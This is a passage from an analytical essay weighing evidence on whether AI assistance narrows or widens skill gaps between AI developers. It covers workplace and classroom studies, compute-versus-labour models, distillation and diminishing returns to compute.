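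Strong and weak performers asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they chose different advice to carry out. Business advice is often right for only some firms. Cutting prices might help a shop with unsold stock but ruin one with thin margins, so the owner has to know which kind of shop it is. The consultants misled by GPT-4's answer about which brand to expand faced much the same difficulty.

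The evidence for why the results differed is weaker than the evidence that they did. In a February 2024 draft, the researchers attributed the difference to weak performers asking harder questions, but they dropped that explanation from the published version. They also randomized only access to the assistant. Owners chose which advice to use, so whatever led the weaker ones to choose badly might also have hurt their businesses in other ways.

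Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, offer a way to reconcile the Kenya and customer-support results. They use "judgement burden" to mean the expertise a person needs to tell which AI output is usable. They argue that AI should help stronger people most when users have to judge the output themselves, and weaker people most when someone else has already checked it, because weaker people then get the knowledge without having to vet it.

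Dang and Nguyen tested the second part of this argument in a first-year economics course at a British university. For one half of the course, students received AI-generated podcasts, study guides and answers to common questions that a tutor had checked. They compared exam marks in that half with marks in the other half and with the previous year's results. The materials were associated with a gain of about 2.3 marks out of 50, and about three-quarters of that came from the weakest fifth of students.

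This fits the argument but doesn't establish it. No group received unchecked AI material, so extra study guides might have helped weak students even if nobody had checked them. The average gain also depends on a few very low marks in the earlier year.

A research team could organise its work in a similar way. If a lagging developer has two excellent researchers and thirty junior ones, the two excellent researchers could check what the agents produce for everyone else. The juniors would then benefit much as the weaker students did, until the agents produced more than two people could check. A leading developer with twenty excellent researchers would reach that point much later.

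### Skill with AI and understanding of the result

It isn't obvious which kind of knowledge makes a person good at using AI. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, to spend at least three hours a day for three days studying how large language models work. They randomly assigned some students to use only the free version of ChatGPT and the rest to use anything except language models. The ChatGPT group averaged 56% on the final exam, and the other group averaged 48%.

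Students' skill in using AI predicted who gained more from ChatGPT, while their grades and prior knowledge of the subject did not. This skill was the ability to write precise prompts, check the answers and refine them. Students who knew little about the subject gained more than advanced students, but only if they had this skill.

Anand and Idan also gave some of the beginners using ChatGPT a map of the important topics and an order in which to study them. These students averaged 45%, compared with 38% for beginners who had only ChatGPT, and their scores varied less. The improvement in the average could be due to chance, but it is consistent with the idea that beginners struggle to frame their questions. Requiring an extra hour of study a day made no difference.

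The trial has serious weaknesses. Twenty people dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and nine dropped out of the group with it, so the two groups that sat the exam may not have been comparable. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of how the researchers measured skill with AI. It lists this skill among students' self-assessments but later states that the researchers inferred it from behaviour.

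If the finding holds up, any widening of skill gaps would favor people who are good at using AI, and they don't necessarily work for the leading developer. A lagging team can't quickly acquire ten years of experience in training large models, but it could probably teach its staff to use agents well in a few months.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, looked at what happens after an agent has finished a task. They analysed results from 54 computer-science students, after excluding five who failed attention checks. The students took a quiz on web programming, then had 50 minutes to build a browser-based variant of tic-tac-toe. Half, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

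Students who had done better on the quiz built better games with the chatbot, but with the agent almost everyone did well and quiz scores no longer predicted the result. Anyone who saw only the finished games would have concluded that the agent had removed the difference in skill.

The researchers then asked the students about their own code, such as what a part was for and what would happen if it changed. Agent users did much worse than chatbot users. In both groups, students with higher quiz scores understood their code better, so the agent had hidden the difference in skill without removing it.

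Finally, the students had 20 minutes to add features, such as a button that resets the game, with only the chatbot to help. The agent users began with better code but extended it about as accurately as the chatbot users. Among students whose first versions were equally good, the agent users did worse, apparently because they understood their code less well.

This last step is weaker evidence for the widening view than it seems. Among agent users, background skill didn't predict how well people extended their code, so experts and novices may have struggled about equally. But the agent group had only 27 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The agent also ran on an older model, GPT-4.1.

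An AI developer's weak understanding of its own code matters most when the agent can't make the next change. A team might have an agent write the code that spreads training across its chips, and then need to adapt that code to new hardware that the agent handles badly. If the team doesn't understand the code well enough to take over, it may have to start again, even though its earlier results looked as good as those of a team that understood its code.

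### Larger percentage gains for less active programmers

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reports results that, at least on the surface, support the view that AI narrows skill gaps. The study followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub through three generations of coding tools: autocomplete, which Copilot offered in 2022; supervised agents, which edit code while the programmer watches; and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone and return finished changes. The researchers matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active person from one year earlier.

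The next table shows how much adoption raised the number of commits 21 to 30 weeks later, grouped by how active people were before adopting. For autonomous agents, the figure is the agents' own commits as a percentage of the person's earlier output.

| Earlier activity | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | +85% | +217% | +105% |
| Second quarter | +26% | +113% | +35% |
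| Third quarter | +21% | +79% | +17% |
| Most active quarter | +21% | +62% | +7% |

The least active programmers had the largest percentage gains from every generation of AI tools. With supervised agents, the least active quarter went from about 0.4 commits a week to about 1.3, and the most active quarter went from about 21 to about 34. The ratio between the two groups halved, from about 52 to 26, but the difference grew from about 20 commits a week to 32.

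Activity is a poor measure of skill, though. A senior engineer who works mostly on a company's private code and contributes to a public project once a month falls into the least active quarter. These results therefore don't contradict those of Daniotti and colleagues, who grouped people by experience. Some of the gains may also reflect when people choose to adopt tools, since programmers who adopted Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, made 23% more commits months later.

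The same study's results for later stages of development better support the widening view. Supervised agents increased lines changed by 741% and commits by 109%. But they increased releases, the versions of a program that developers publish for others to use, by only 20%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller increase in releases to the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes, combining them and deciding what to ship.

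They estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for this human effort, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. (At zero, extra code would be useless without more human effort, and at high values code could almost replace human effort.) In their model, if a stage's output depends equally on incoming code and human effort, even an unlimited supply of code would raise that output by only about 26%.

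When code is abundant, reviewing and choosing limit what each team can produce, so any advantage a leading developer has in them matters more, and its advantage in writing code matters less. The widening view therefore depends on the leader being further ahead in the work that agents leave to people than in the work they take over, not on experts gaining more on coding tasks.

### Whether practice and better tools remove the advantage

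Someone who thinks AI narrows skill gaps can accept that framing and checking matter, but still expect both to matter less as users learn and tools improve. Better tools could narrow the gap a lot, because being bad at catching mistakes does little harm when there are few to catch. Suppose the agent in the expert and novice example now gets only one analysis in twenty wrong, and neither person has become better at checking. The expert then averages the equivalent of 18.4 good analyses a week and the novice 16.6. The ratio is 1.1, compared with 2 when they worked by hand and 4 with the worse agent.

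Tools did improve in this way during the period Anthropic studied. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026. Demirer and colleagues also found that Claude Code's effect on its earliest adopters rose sharply once Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5. They saw no such rise among early adopters of Copilot in 2022, who kept using the same underlying model. They conclude that better models, not practice, account for most of the growth in gains. This supports the part of the reply about tools and weakens the part about learning.

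But people also give better tools harder work. The estimated value of the average Claude Code session rose by 27% over the same seven months. Success rates rose for people in software jobs and for everyone else, but the five-point gap between them stayed the same. If users keep raising the difficulty until the agent fails about as often as before, checking stays just as important. Frontier research is especially likely to follow this pattern, because a team gains no lead from a result that any team's agent can reliably produce.

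Users can learn some of what they need. Anand and Idan's topic map seemed to help beginners, and the support workers who followed their assistant's advice closely kept some of their speed during outages. It is more doubtful that people learn to check an agent's work while the agent does most of it. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who accepted the agent's changes file by file answered 78% of the questions about their code correctly, compared with 62% for those who let changes through automatically. The groups had only seven and six students, and the first group knew somewhat more to begin with. Even that group understood its code less well than the average student who had only the chatbot.

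Junior researchers who have agents write everything from their first day may therefore be slow to learn enough to supervise those agents. A leading developer has this problem with its new staff too, but if it employs more people who learned to train large models before agents existed, they can check the agents' work while the newer staff learn.

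## The view that compute decides, whoever gains most from AI help

Researchers have to train a model to test a new training method, and results from small models don't always hold for larger ones. On the third view, lagging developers trail mainly because they have less compute for experiments and final models, so narrowing skill gaps among researchers would do little to help them catch up.

AI developers differ greatly in compute but may differ much less in skill. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in its essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, writes that they have world-class talent and that compute limits their ability to keep up.

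Data on finished models also support this view. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It separated the effect of training compute on scores in a test of knowledge and reasoning from the effects of methods known across the field and of each developer's own methods. Among the best-scoring models, compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance. Across all models, an otherwise similar model with ten times the compute of one that scored 50% would score about 69%.

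This counts against the idea that secret know-how explains most of the leaders' advantage. Over the period, the top model's training compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while shared methods became only 7.5 times as efficient. But the researchers left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and relied on outside estimates of the compute used to train some of the largest models. Their figures also cover only each model's training, not the experiments before it.

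### A model with labour and compute

Suppose a developer's research output is the square root of the product of its labour and its compute. Doubling either one raises output by 41%, and doubling both doubles it. If the leader has twice the labour and ten times the compute of a lagging developer, its output is about 4.5 times as large (the square root of 20).

Both developers then get AI help that favours weaker researchers, raising effective labour by 50% at the lagging developer and by 10% at the leader. The leader's advantage in labour falls from 2 times to about 1.47 times, a reduction as large as any that the workplace studies imply, but its advantage in output falls only to 3.8 times. The lagging developer produces 22% more and the leader 5% more, which leaves the absolute difference between their outputs almost unchanged.

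Even if AI removed the whole difference in labour, the leader would produce 3.2 times as much, because it would still have ten times the compute. To match the leader's output, the lagging developer would need to increase its effective labour 22-fold while the leader's rose by 10%.

The square-root model is fairly favourable to the levelling view, because in it extra labour can always partly make up for missing compute. Suppose instead that researchers at both developers already have more ideas than they can test. The lagging developer has enough compute for 20 experiments a month and the leader has enough for 200. If AI helps people think of ideas and write code faster, the queue for the chips gets longer, but neither developer runs more experiments. The leader still runs ten times as many, whoever gains more from AI.

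### From more code to more research

A large gain in coding can produce a smaller gain in research, according to a calculation by Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR. Anthropic had reported that its contributors each merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI did not help with the other half. Applying the same square-root rule to code and other work, Kwa calculated that eight times the code is worth about 2.8 times the research labour.

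Research also needs compute. Kwa used a formula that raises the speed-up in labour to the power 0.55 and the growth in compute to the power 0.45, which is close to the square-root model above. Under this formula, if researchers work 2.8 times as fast but compute stays the same, research as a whole is only 1.77 times as fast.

Some of the code may also be worth less than it used to be. A rough estimate from METR's first trial suggests that programmers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become wordier to the same degree, the estimated speed-up of its researchers drops to around two. People also use agents to write things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for monitoring a long-running job. Kwa's central estimate takes these doubts into account and puts the speed-up at about 2.5. Some of Kwa's colleagues think the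 doubts deserve more weight.

Kwa leaves open the possibility that faster coding helps. If each piece of research needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding would only free the half of researchers' time that used to go on code. They could then do twice as much other work, which would require only twice as much code. Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, so either researchers can put the extra code to use or they are wasting most of it. This argument is about the balance between coding and other work, not how tightly compute limits both.

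Under Kwa's formula, AI assistance can do little to close the gap between developers. Ten times the compute makes research 2.8 times as fast. To offset that, AI would have to speed up the lagging developer's researchers 6.6 times as much as the leader's. Kwa's central estimate of the total speed-up at Anthropic is 2.5 times, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would still be behind even if it got that whole speed-up and the leader got none. Kwa also estimates that compute grows about threefold a year. By the same formula, one year of that growth accelerates research about as much as the entire 2.5-fold speed-up of researchers does.

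Compute and labour may not combine in this way. In interviews held in March 2024 for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former researchers at leading AI companies considered what would happen if 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each employee. Most said the main limit would be the time that experiments take to run. They guessed that 900 times the labour would make progress 2 to 20 times as fast. The square-root model would give 30, so these researchers seem to think that compute limits progress more tightly than the model implies. But the sample was small, and they were guessing about a situation that nobody has seen.

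Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily compute and researchers substitute for each other, using spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years. If developers respond to that by buying far more compute per employee, the two are probably easy to substitute. Measured this way, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, compared with one in the square-root model. But the largest models also grew, so experiments near the frontier became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted the frontier experiments developers could afford instead of raw compute, the elasticity was about zero, as in the example where faster researchers only lengthen the queue for the chips.

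The data can't settle which version is right. There are 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every developer's research compute was always a third of its training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu also worked on, calls the findings inconclusive. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors add that the evidence for any single bottleneck, including experiments, is not overwhelming.

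This uncertainty matters a great deal for whether AI research could accelerate without more chips, but less for whether lagging developers catch up. If labour and compute start with equal weight and the elasticity is 2.58, the leader's advantage in the worked example falls from 5.4 to 4.5. The gap narrows only slightly more than in the square-root model because the leader still has ten times as many chips, even though people can easily substitute for them.

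### Inventing, copying and distillation

A lagging developer can also try to get more out of the compute it has. Epoch AI considers three ways to do this: invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the lagging developer more than the leaders. If a new method lets everybody train the same model with a third of the compute, a tenfold gap stays tenfold. To close it, the method would have to improve the lagging developer's efficiency by ten times the factor it improves the leader's.

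Of the three, only invention can put a lagging developer ahead. A team with few chips has to look for methods that need fewer, and it risks less on an untested idea because its training runs are smaller. DeepSeek, for example, developed a way to cut the memory a model needs while generating text, and a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that uses less compute.

But inventing methods takes experiments, which already use most of the compute at AI companies. Some methods also save more compute at larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms improved the efficiency of initial training by 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times a year at the frontier. OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, developed modern language models, the laws that predict how they improve with scale, and reasoning models. Epoch AI therefore thinks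 invention is more likely to favour the leaders.

Scarcity of compute probably makes poorer developers more efficient, but they can't easily keep the benefit to themselves. DeepSeek published its methods, so a leader with ten times as many chips can use them too. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

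Copying lets a lagging developer skip many of the leader's failed experiments. After Google DeepMind showed that its AlphaFold 2 model could predict the shapes of proteins, a small academic team that knew the general design but not the details built a similar model, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and Epoch AI estimates that it took about half the compute.

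Similarly, several developers released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI announcing o1, the first such model. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took a tenth of the compute that o1 did, although the figure for o1 is little more than a guess. These cases suggest that knowing an approach works helps a team a lot, because it can then put all its effort into that approach. SemiAnalysis, which tracks the AI industry, finds that open models have needed half as long to catch up with each new generation.

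Still, Epoch AI doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold gap. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving meanwhile. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying can't have saved them most of the compute that experiments require. Leaders copy too, and may do it faster. Epoch AI has heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1.

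Distillation has the best chance of meeting the condition, because the leader already has the stronger model and gains comparatively little from training on its own outputs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 documents, which found that Chinese organisations are using increasingly sophisticated ways to train on American models' outputs. Distillation doesn't need much data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 4 billion tokens, or pieces of words, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

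How much compute distillation saves depends on the test. With distillation from R1, Alibaba's Qwen models could match other models' scores on a test of graduate-level science with several times less initial training compute, and on a mathematics test with at least a hundred times less. Such narrow tests probably exaggerate the benefit. On a broader set of tests, Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only one of the reasons. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold across a wide range of abilities.

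The next table shows how R1's abilities survived in smaller models. Sizes are the number of parameters a model uses at a time.

| Model | Size | Mathematics (MATH) | Science (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled into Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled into Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled into Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

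The 7-billion-parameter model scores almost as well as R1 in mathematics but more than 20 points lower in science. A developer that relies on distillation can therefore seem to have nearly caught up on one test while still being far behind on another. But a distilled model isn't always worse than the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, points to the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1.

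Distillation also leaves a lot of compute-heavy work to do. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be (2026)*, an essay from a developer that uses the technique, describes distilled data as mostly a starting point. The larger gains come afterwards, from training the model on problems whose answers a computer can check. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* likewise describes the benefits as very uneven, and largest for developers that don't yet have their own training process. Leading developers can also limit what others distil by keeping their best models to themselves.

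Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but doesn't close it. For instance, if distillation saved a lagging developer four-fifths of the compute, the gap would effectively become twofold. Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence is patchy and doesn't rule out that another breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change this conclusion.

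### Diminishing returns to compute

The compute view assumes that having ten times the compute will continue to give a developer a meaningful lead. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that it won't. They compare a developer whose training budget stays fixed at $1,000 with one whose budget grows about 3.6-fold a year. Chips and algorithms improve for both, so even the fixed budget buys the equivalent of 3.9 times as much compute each year.

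Their argument rests on a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

Here C is effective compute, measured in arithmetic operations, and 1.7 is the lowest loss any model can reach. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining loss above 1.7, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before. A developer with 10^24 operations has a loss 0.061 higher than one with 10^25. If both get a hundred times as much compute, the gap in compute is still tenfold, but the difference in loss falls to 0.030.

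In Gundlach and colleagues' scenario, the gap between the budgets also widens, so the difference in loss grows at first. With these numbers, the difference peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks towards zero. With an older estimate of how fast returns diminish, it peaks after about ten years.

In data from Gundlach and colleagues, the best models at a fixed low price have come much closer to the best models overall. But leaders sell cheap models too, so this doesn't show that poorer developers are catching up. At a fixed number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap to the best models overall seems to have stayed constant or grown. The researchers call these data inconclusive, and they are unsure whether their argument applies to models that learn by trial and error, since such models can go beyond predicting human text.

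*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same authors, shows that the conclusion depends on the choice of measure. It proves that the gap must eventually close on any score that has a maximum. If a score can rise forever, the gap persists unless the score grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

Two models can converge on one measure while diverging on another. Suppose the leader's model makes a mistake on 1% of the steps in a task and the lagging developer's on 2%. The leader's model then has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake, and the lagging developer's has the same chance of completing about 34. If both error rates later fall to a tenth of what they were, the difference between them shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.1. But the models can now complete about 693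 and 346 steps with the same 50% chance, so the difference in the length of task they can handle has grown tenfold.

The measure with a maximum may suit a government worried about one dangerous ability. Once a lagging developer's model can do the dangerous thing reliably, the leader's better model matters little, so limits on chips would only delay the problem. A race for the most capable model is different, because developers compete on whatever the best models can't yet do. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. On that scale, a constant tenfold gap in compute should leave a constant gap in capability.

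Convergence also depends on lagging developers benefiting from better algorithms. Fogelson and colleagues assume for simplicity that all developers do. If leaders kept more of their discoveries secret, catching up would take longer, but it would still happen eventually on measures with a maximum, as long as some progress was shared.

### A few outstanding researchers

The calculations so far assume that enough average researchers could replace an outstanding one. One researcher in Forethought's interviews thought that the value of experiments probably follows a power law, with a few worth far more than all the others. If so, choosing the right experiments could matter more than how fast the average researcher works.

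Suppose one idea in a hundred leads to a real improvement and a developer can test 20 ideas a month. If it picks them at random, it finds an improvement every five months on average. If it hires someone who can recognise four-fifths of the bad ideas in advance without throwing out any good ones, it finds almost one a month, as if it had nearly five times the compute.

This complicates the compute view, because the fewer experiments a developer can run, the more it needs to choose them well. But it doesn't support the levelling view either, since a tool that makes average programmers faster doesn't supply this kind of judgement. AI would close much of the gap only if it could choose experiments about as well as the best people can, and if leaders gained less from that because they already employ such people. The gains from choosing better may also be limited. Another interviewed researcher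 argued that many people are already excellent at choosing experiments, and that noisy results prevent them from getting much better.

For now, leading developers can more easily hire outstanding people. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. But a lagging developer needs only a few outstanding people. In the square-root model, making its whole staff 50% faster raises its output by 22%, much less than the gain from the one good hire in the example.

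## Which research tasks favour the weaker team and which the stronger

Careful studies of AI assistance disagree partly because they tested different kinds of work. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten recent studies that compared stronger and weaker workers. Seven found that AI narrowed the gap in advertising, law, programming, consulting, professional writing, customer support and taxi driving. The other three found that it widened the gap in investment analysis, running a business and competitive debating.

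A lawyer can often use a sound draft with few changes, but an investor who reads ten plausible analyses still has to decide which one to act on. Frontier research involves both kinds of work, so AI help could favour the weaker team on some tasks and the stronger team on others.

### When AI adds the same amount for everyone

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, give a simple account of levelling in the paper's March version. On tasks where AI can stand in for human skill, a worker's output is

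output = φh + αA

Here h is the worker's ability, φ is the output per unit of ability, A is the AI's capability, and α is the output added per unit of that capability. The AI adds the same amount, αA, to every worker's output, so the proportional gain, αA/(φh), shrinks as ability rises.

Suppose two workers produce 10 and 4 units on their own, and AI adds 3 units to each. They then produce 13 and 7. The stronger worker gains 30% and the weaker one 75%, so the ratio of their outputs falls from 2.5 to 1.86, but the difference is still 6 units.

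Meng and Chen fitted their model to published results and found that AI adds about half as much output as an average worker produces. That shrinks the spread of output, relative to its average, by about a third. But the published results include the writing and customer-support studies, so the fit shows only that the model can reproduce levelling.

The formula also gives everyone the same absolute gain, whereas in the support data the best workers gained nothing. Benzell and Myers handle this better by assuming that workers hand a task to the AI only if it does the task better than they do. A tool can then raise people to its own level, but it adds nothing for those already above it.

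AI doesn't narrow the relative gap between workers if it raises everyone's output by the same percentage. If one worker produces 10 units and another produces 4, a tool that raises both outputs by 40% brings them to 14 and 5.6, and the ratio is still 2.5. If the stronger worker also uses the tool better, the ratio grows. Agents that carry out a researcher's requests may be closer to this case, because their value depends on what the researcher asks for.

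### When the team has to choose

Suppose AI proposes ten experiments, two of which would lead to an improvement, and each team has enough compute to run two. A team that spots the good ones 80% of the time gets 1.6 good results on average, while a team that spots them 30% of the time gets 0.6. The stronger team gets 2.7 times as many good results from the same ten proposals.

Whether AI widened the gap depends on how the teams worked before they used it. If each team had time to work out only two ideas, each with a one-in-five chance of success, both teams averaged 0.4 good results, because neither had spare ideas to choose from. The stronger team's judgement became useful only once it had more proposals than it could run. If its researchers were already choosing among twenty ideas of their own, ten more from an AI would make less difference.

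More compute or a more reliable AI would reduce the advantage of choosing experiments well. With enough compute to run all ten, both teams would find the two good ones. If instead eight of the AI's ten proposals were good, a team that picked two at random would average 1.6 good results, compared with 2 for a team with perfect judgement.

The additive and selection models can apply to the same team. Suppose the units in the earlier example are experiments a team can set up in a month, so AI raises the weaker team's total from four to seven. If the team has enough compute to run only four, the extra three help only if it can tell which four to choose. If one experiment in five succeeds, running four at random gives 0.8 good results on average, the same as before. Choosing perfectly would give about 1.4.

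Judgement matters even more when teams can expand everything else. Fourie's *AI and the Research Team* models a laboratory whose output depends on its leader's judgement, which is fixed, and on execution, such as coding and collecting data, which it can buy. With Fourie's benchmark values, a laboratory with twice the judgement of another produces about 1.3 times as much if both have the same amount of execution. If both can buy as much execution as they find worthwhile, the better-led laboratory buys and produces twice as much as the other.

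Once both laboratories can do that, cheaper execution raises their output by the same percentage, so the ratio stays at two. In this model, AI would widen the gap mainly by removing a staff shortage that had held back the better-led laboratory. But Fourie assumes that a laboratory can buy all the execution it wants at a fixed price, which describes the market for AI chips poorly.

A lagging developer could try to hire people who choose experiments well, but AI may make such people harder to recognise. Meng and Chen argue that when AI improves everyone's work, a trial task reveals less about an applicant's ability, so employers rely more on credentials. They call this effect on credentials an untested hypothesis. If it holds for AI researchers, lagging developers would have to compete harder for people with a proven record, who already cost the most.

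### Three conditions for levelling

Dang and Nguyen sort earlier studies in a way that fits both models. In the studies that found AI narrowed skill gaps, it either supplied expertise that weaker users lacked or did work it was reliably good at. In the studies that found it widened gaps or did harm, users had to judge the output themselves.

Inexperienced sales agents in online retail gained nearly six times as much from AI help as experienced ones. In high-school mathematics, however, pupils with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did better in practice sessions but worse in an exam taken without it. A version with safeguards largely avoided this harm.

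For research teams, this suggests three conditions under which AI help should favour the weaker one:

- The tool carries expertise that the team lacks.
- The tool's output is reliable.
- The team can detect errors cheaply.

Dang and Nguyen's point about who does the checking extends to research, where an automatic test can sometimes do what a tutor did in their economics course. Quick tests can also partly make up for poor reliability, so a team can work with an agent that fails half the time if a five-minute test exposes every failure. But neither reliability nor quick checking gives a weaker team any special advantage if it already knew what the tool knows.

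These conditions are less certain than they look. Dang and Nguyen sorted studies whose results they already knew, so the fit is unsurprising. And programming is easier to check than most work, yet Daniotti and colleagues found that only experienced open-source programmers gained. This may be because tests catch crashes more easily than bad design, but that is a guess.

All of the experiments are also limited in what they can show about whole teams. Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that they compare people doing the same task, whereas juniors and seniors typically do different ones. An AI company's junior staff might use AI to write code while its senior staff use it to choose projects. AI could then narrow the gap between two companies' juniors and widen it between their seniors, and an experiment on coding would show only the narrowing.

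### The six phases of AI research

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides research at a leading AI company into six phases and more than sixty tasks. O\*NET is an American database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 occupations. Epoch AI also rates how far current AI automates each research task, from 0 (not used) to 5 (little or no human involvement). It calls these ratings quite subjective, and they don't show who gains most.

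The next table applies the three conditions to one task from each phase. Every placement is an inference, because none of the studies measured stronger and weaker AI research teams. The last column gives the nearest measurement from other kinds of work.

| Phase | Example task | Team that AI help probably favours | Nearest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | Whether to scale up a new training recipe | Stronger | Business owners in Kenya choosing which advice to follow |
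| Design | Planning a fair comparison of two training methods | Unclear | None |
| Build | Writing the code for an experiment | Weaker, if good tests exist | Programming studies, with mixed results |
| Run | Watching a training run and fixing failures | Weaker, for common failures | Support workers' larger gains on unfamiliar problems |
| Analyse | Judging whether a higher score is a real improvement | Stronger | Consultants whom GPT-4 misled |
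| Communicate | Writing a memo on the results | Weaker | Writing experiments |

Building comes close to meeting all three conditions. A model trained on public code can write code using libraries that a small team has never used, and the team can often test whether a program works. But research code can go wrong without crashing. If an agent accidentally puts some test questions into the training data, the model trained on that data will score higher. The higher score then looks like a discovery, and the team will look for the mistake only if someone finds the score suspicious.

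Many problems in running experiments are easier to check. If a chip fails at night, an agent that recognises the error can restart training from the last saved copy of the model, and the team soon sees whether that worked. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports, based on colleagues' accounts, that agents are excellent at troubleshooting the company's own research systems. One team has stopped holding help sessions for researchers. The agents' help probably narrows gaps among OpenAI's staff, but these accounts don't show how well an agent would handle a lagging developer's systems.

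Some failures take more compute to fix. Suppose a model's error jumps halfway through a three-month training run. The team wastes weeks of compute if it carries on and the problem is serious, but it also wastes compute if it goes back to an earlier copy of the model and the problem was harmless. A team that has seen many such jumps can better judge whether the agent's advice is right.

Deciding whether to scale up a recipe meets none of the conditions well. Much of the relevant expertise is in a company's unpublished results, AI advice can be plausible and wrong, and the team finds out whether the advice was right only after it has used the compute. OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. High-level planning accounts for a minimal share of what its agents write. That share may understate their influence, since one paragraph of advice can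 settle a large decision. But if agents do little of the deciding, they have so far changed the gap in judgement between teams very little.

Analysis is also hard to check. An agent may report that a new method raised a model's score by two points, but the score may vary by that much when the same training starts from different random values. Repeating the run several times would help show whether the gain is real, but that takes compute, which a lagging developer has less of.

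Experiment design partly favours the weaker team and partly the stronger one. An AI can tell an inexperienced team which controls an experiment needs, because textbooks cover that, and a colleague can check the plan before anyone runs the experiment. It is harder to check whether the question is worth asking, and this favours the stronger team. Memo writing favours the weaker team, since a manager can read a memo in a few minutes, but better memos probably do little to help a lagging developer catch up.

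The overall effect depends on how the tasks combine. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models research as a set of tasks in which the ones AI can't do limit the gains from the ones it can. If research needed all of its tasks in fixed proportions and AI did nine-tenths of them instantly and for free, a team could work at most ten times as fast. Any remaining difference between two such teams would come from the tasks that people still do.

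### Why the effect can reverse as AI improves

Benzell and Myers show that AI can first narrow a gap and then widen it, even if the workers never change. In their basic model, output is the square root of the product of a worker's skills at two tasks. To apply this to teams, suppose a strong team has a skill of 9 at both coding and judgement, and a weak team has 4 at both, so they produce 9 and 4 respectively. Both teams then get an AI that can only code, and each uses it if it codes better than the team does.

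The last column of the table gives the ratio if coding is a poorer substitute for judgement, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 instead of the 1 implied by the square-root rule.

| AI's coding skill | Outputs | Difference | Ratio | Ratio with elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 9 and 4 | 5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 9 | 9 and 6 | 3 | 1.50 | 1.63 |
| 16 | 12 and 8 | 4 | 1.50 | 1.80 |
| 36 | 18 and 12 | 6 | 1.50 | 2.00 |

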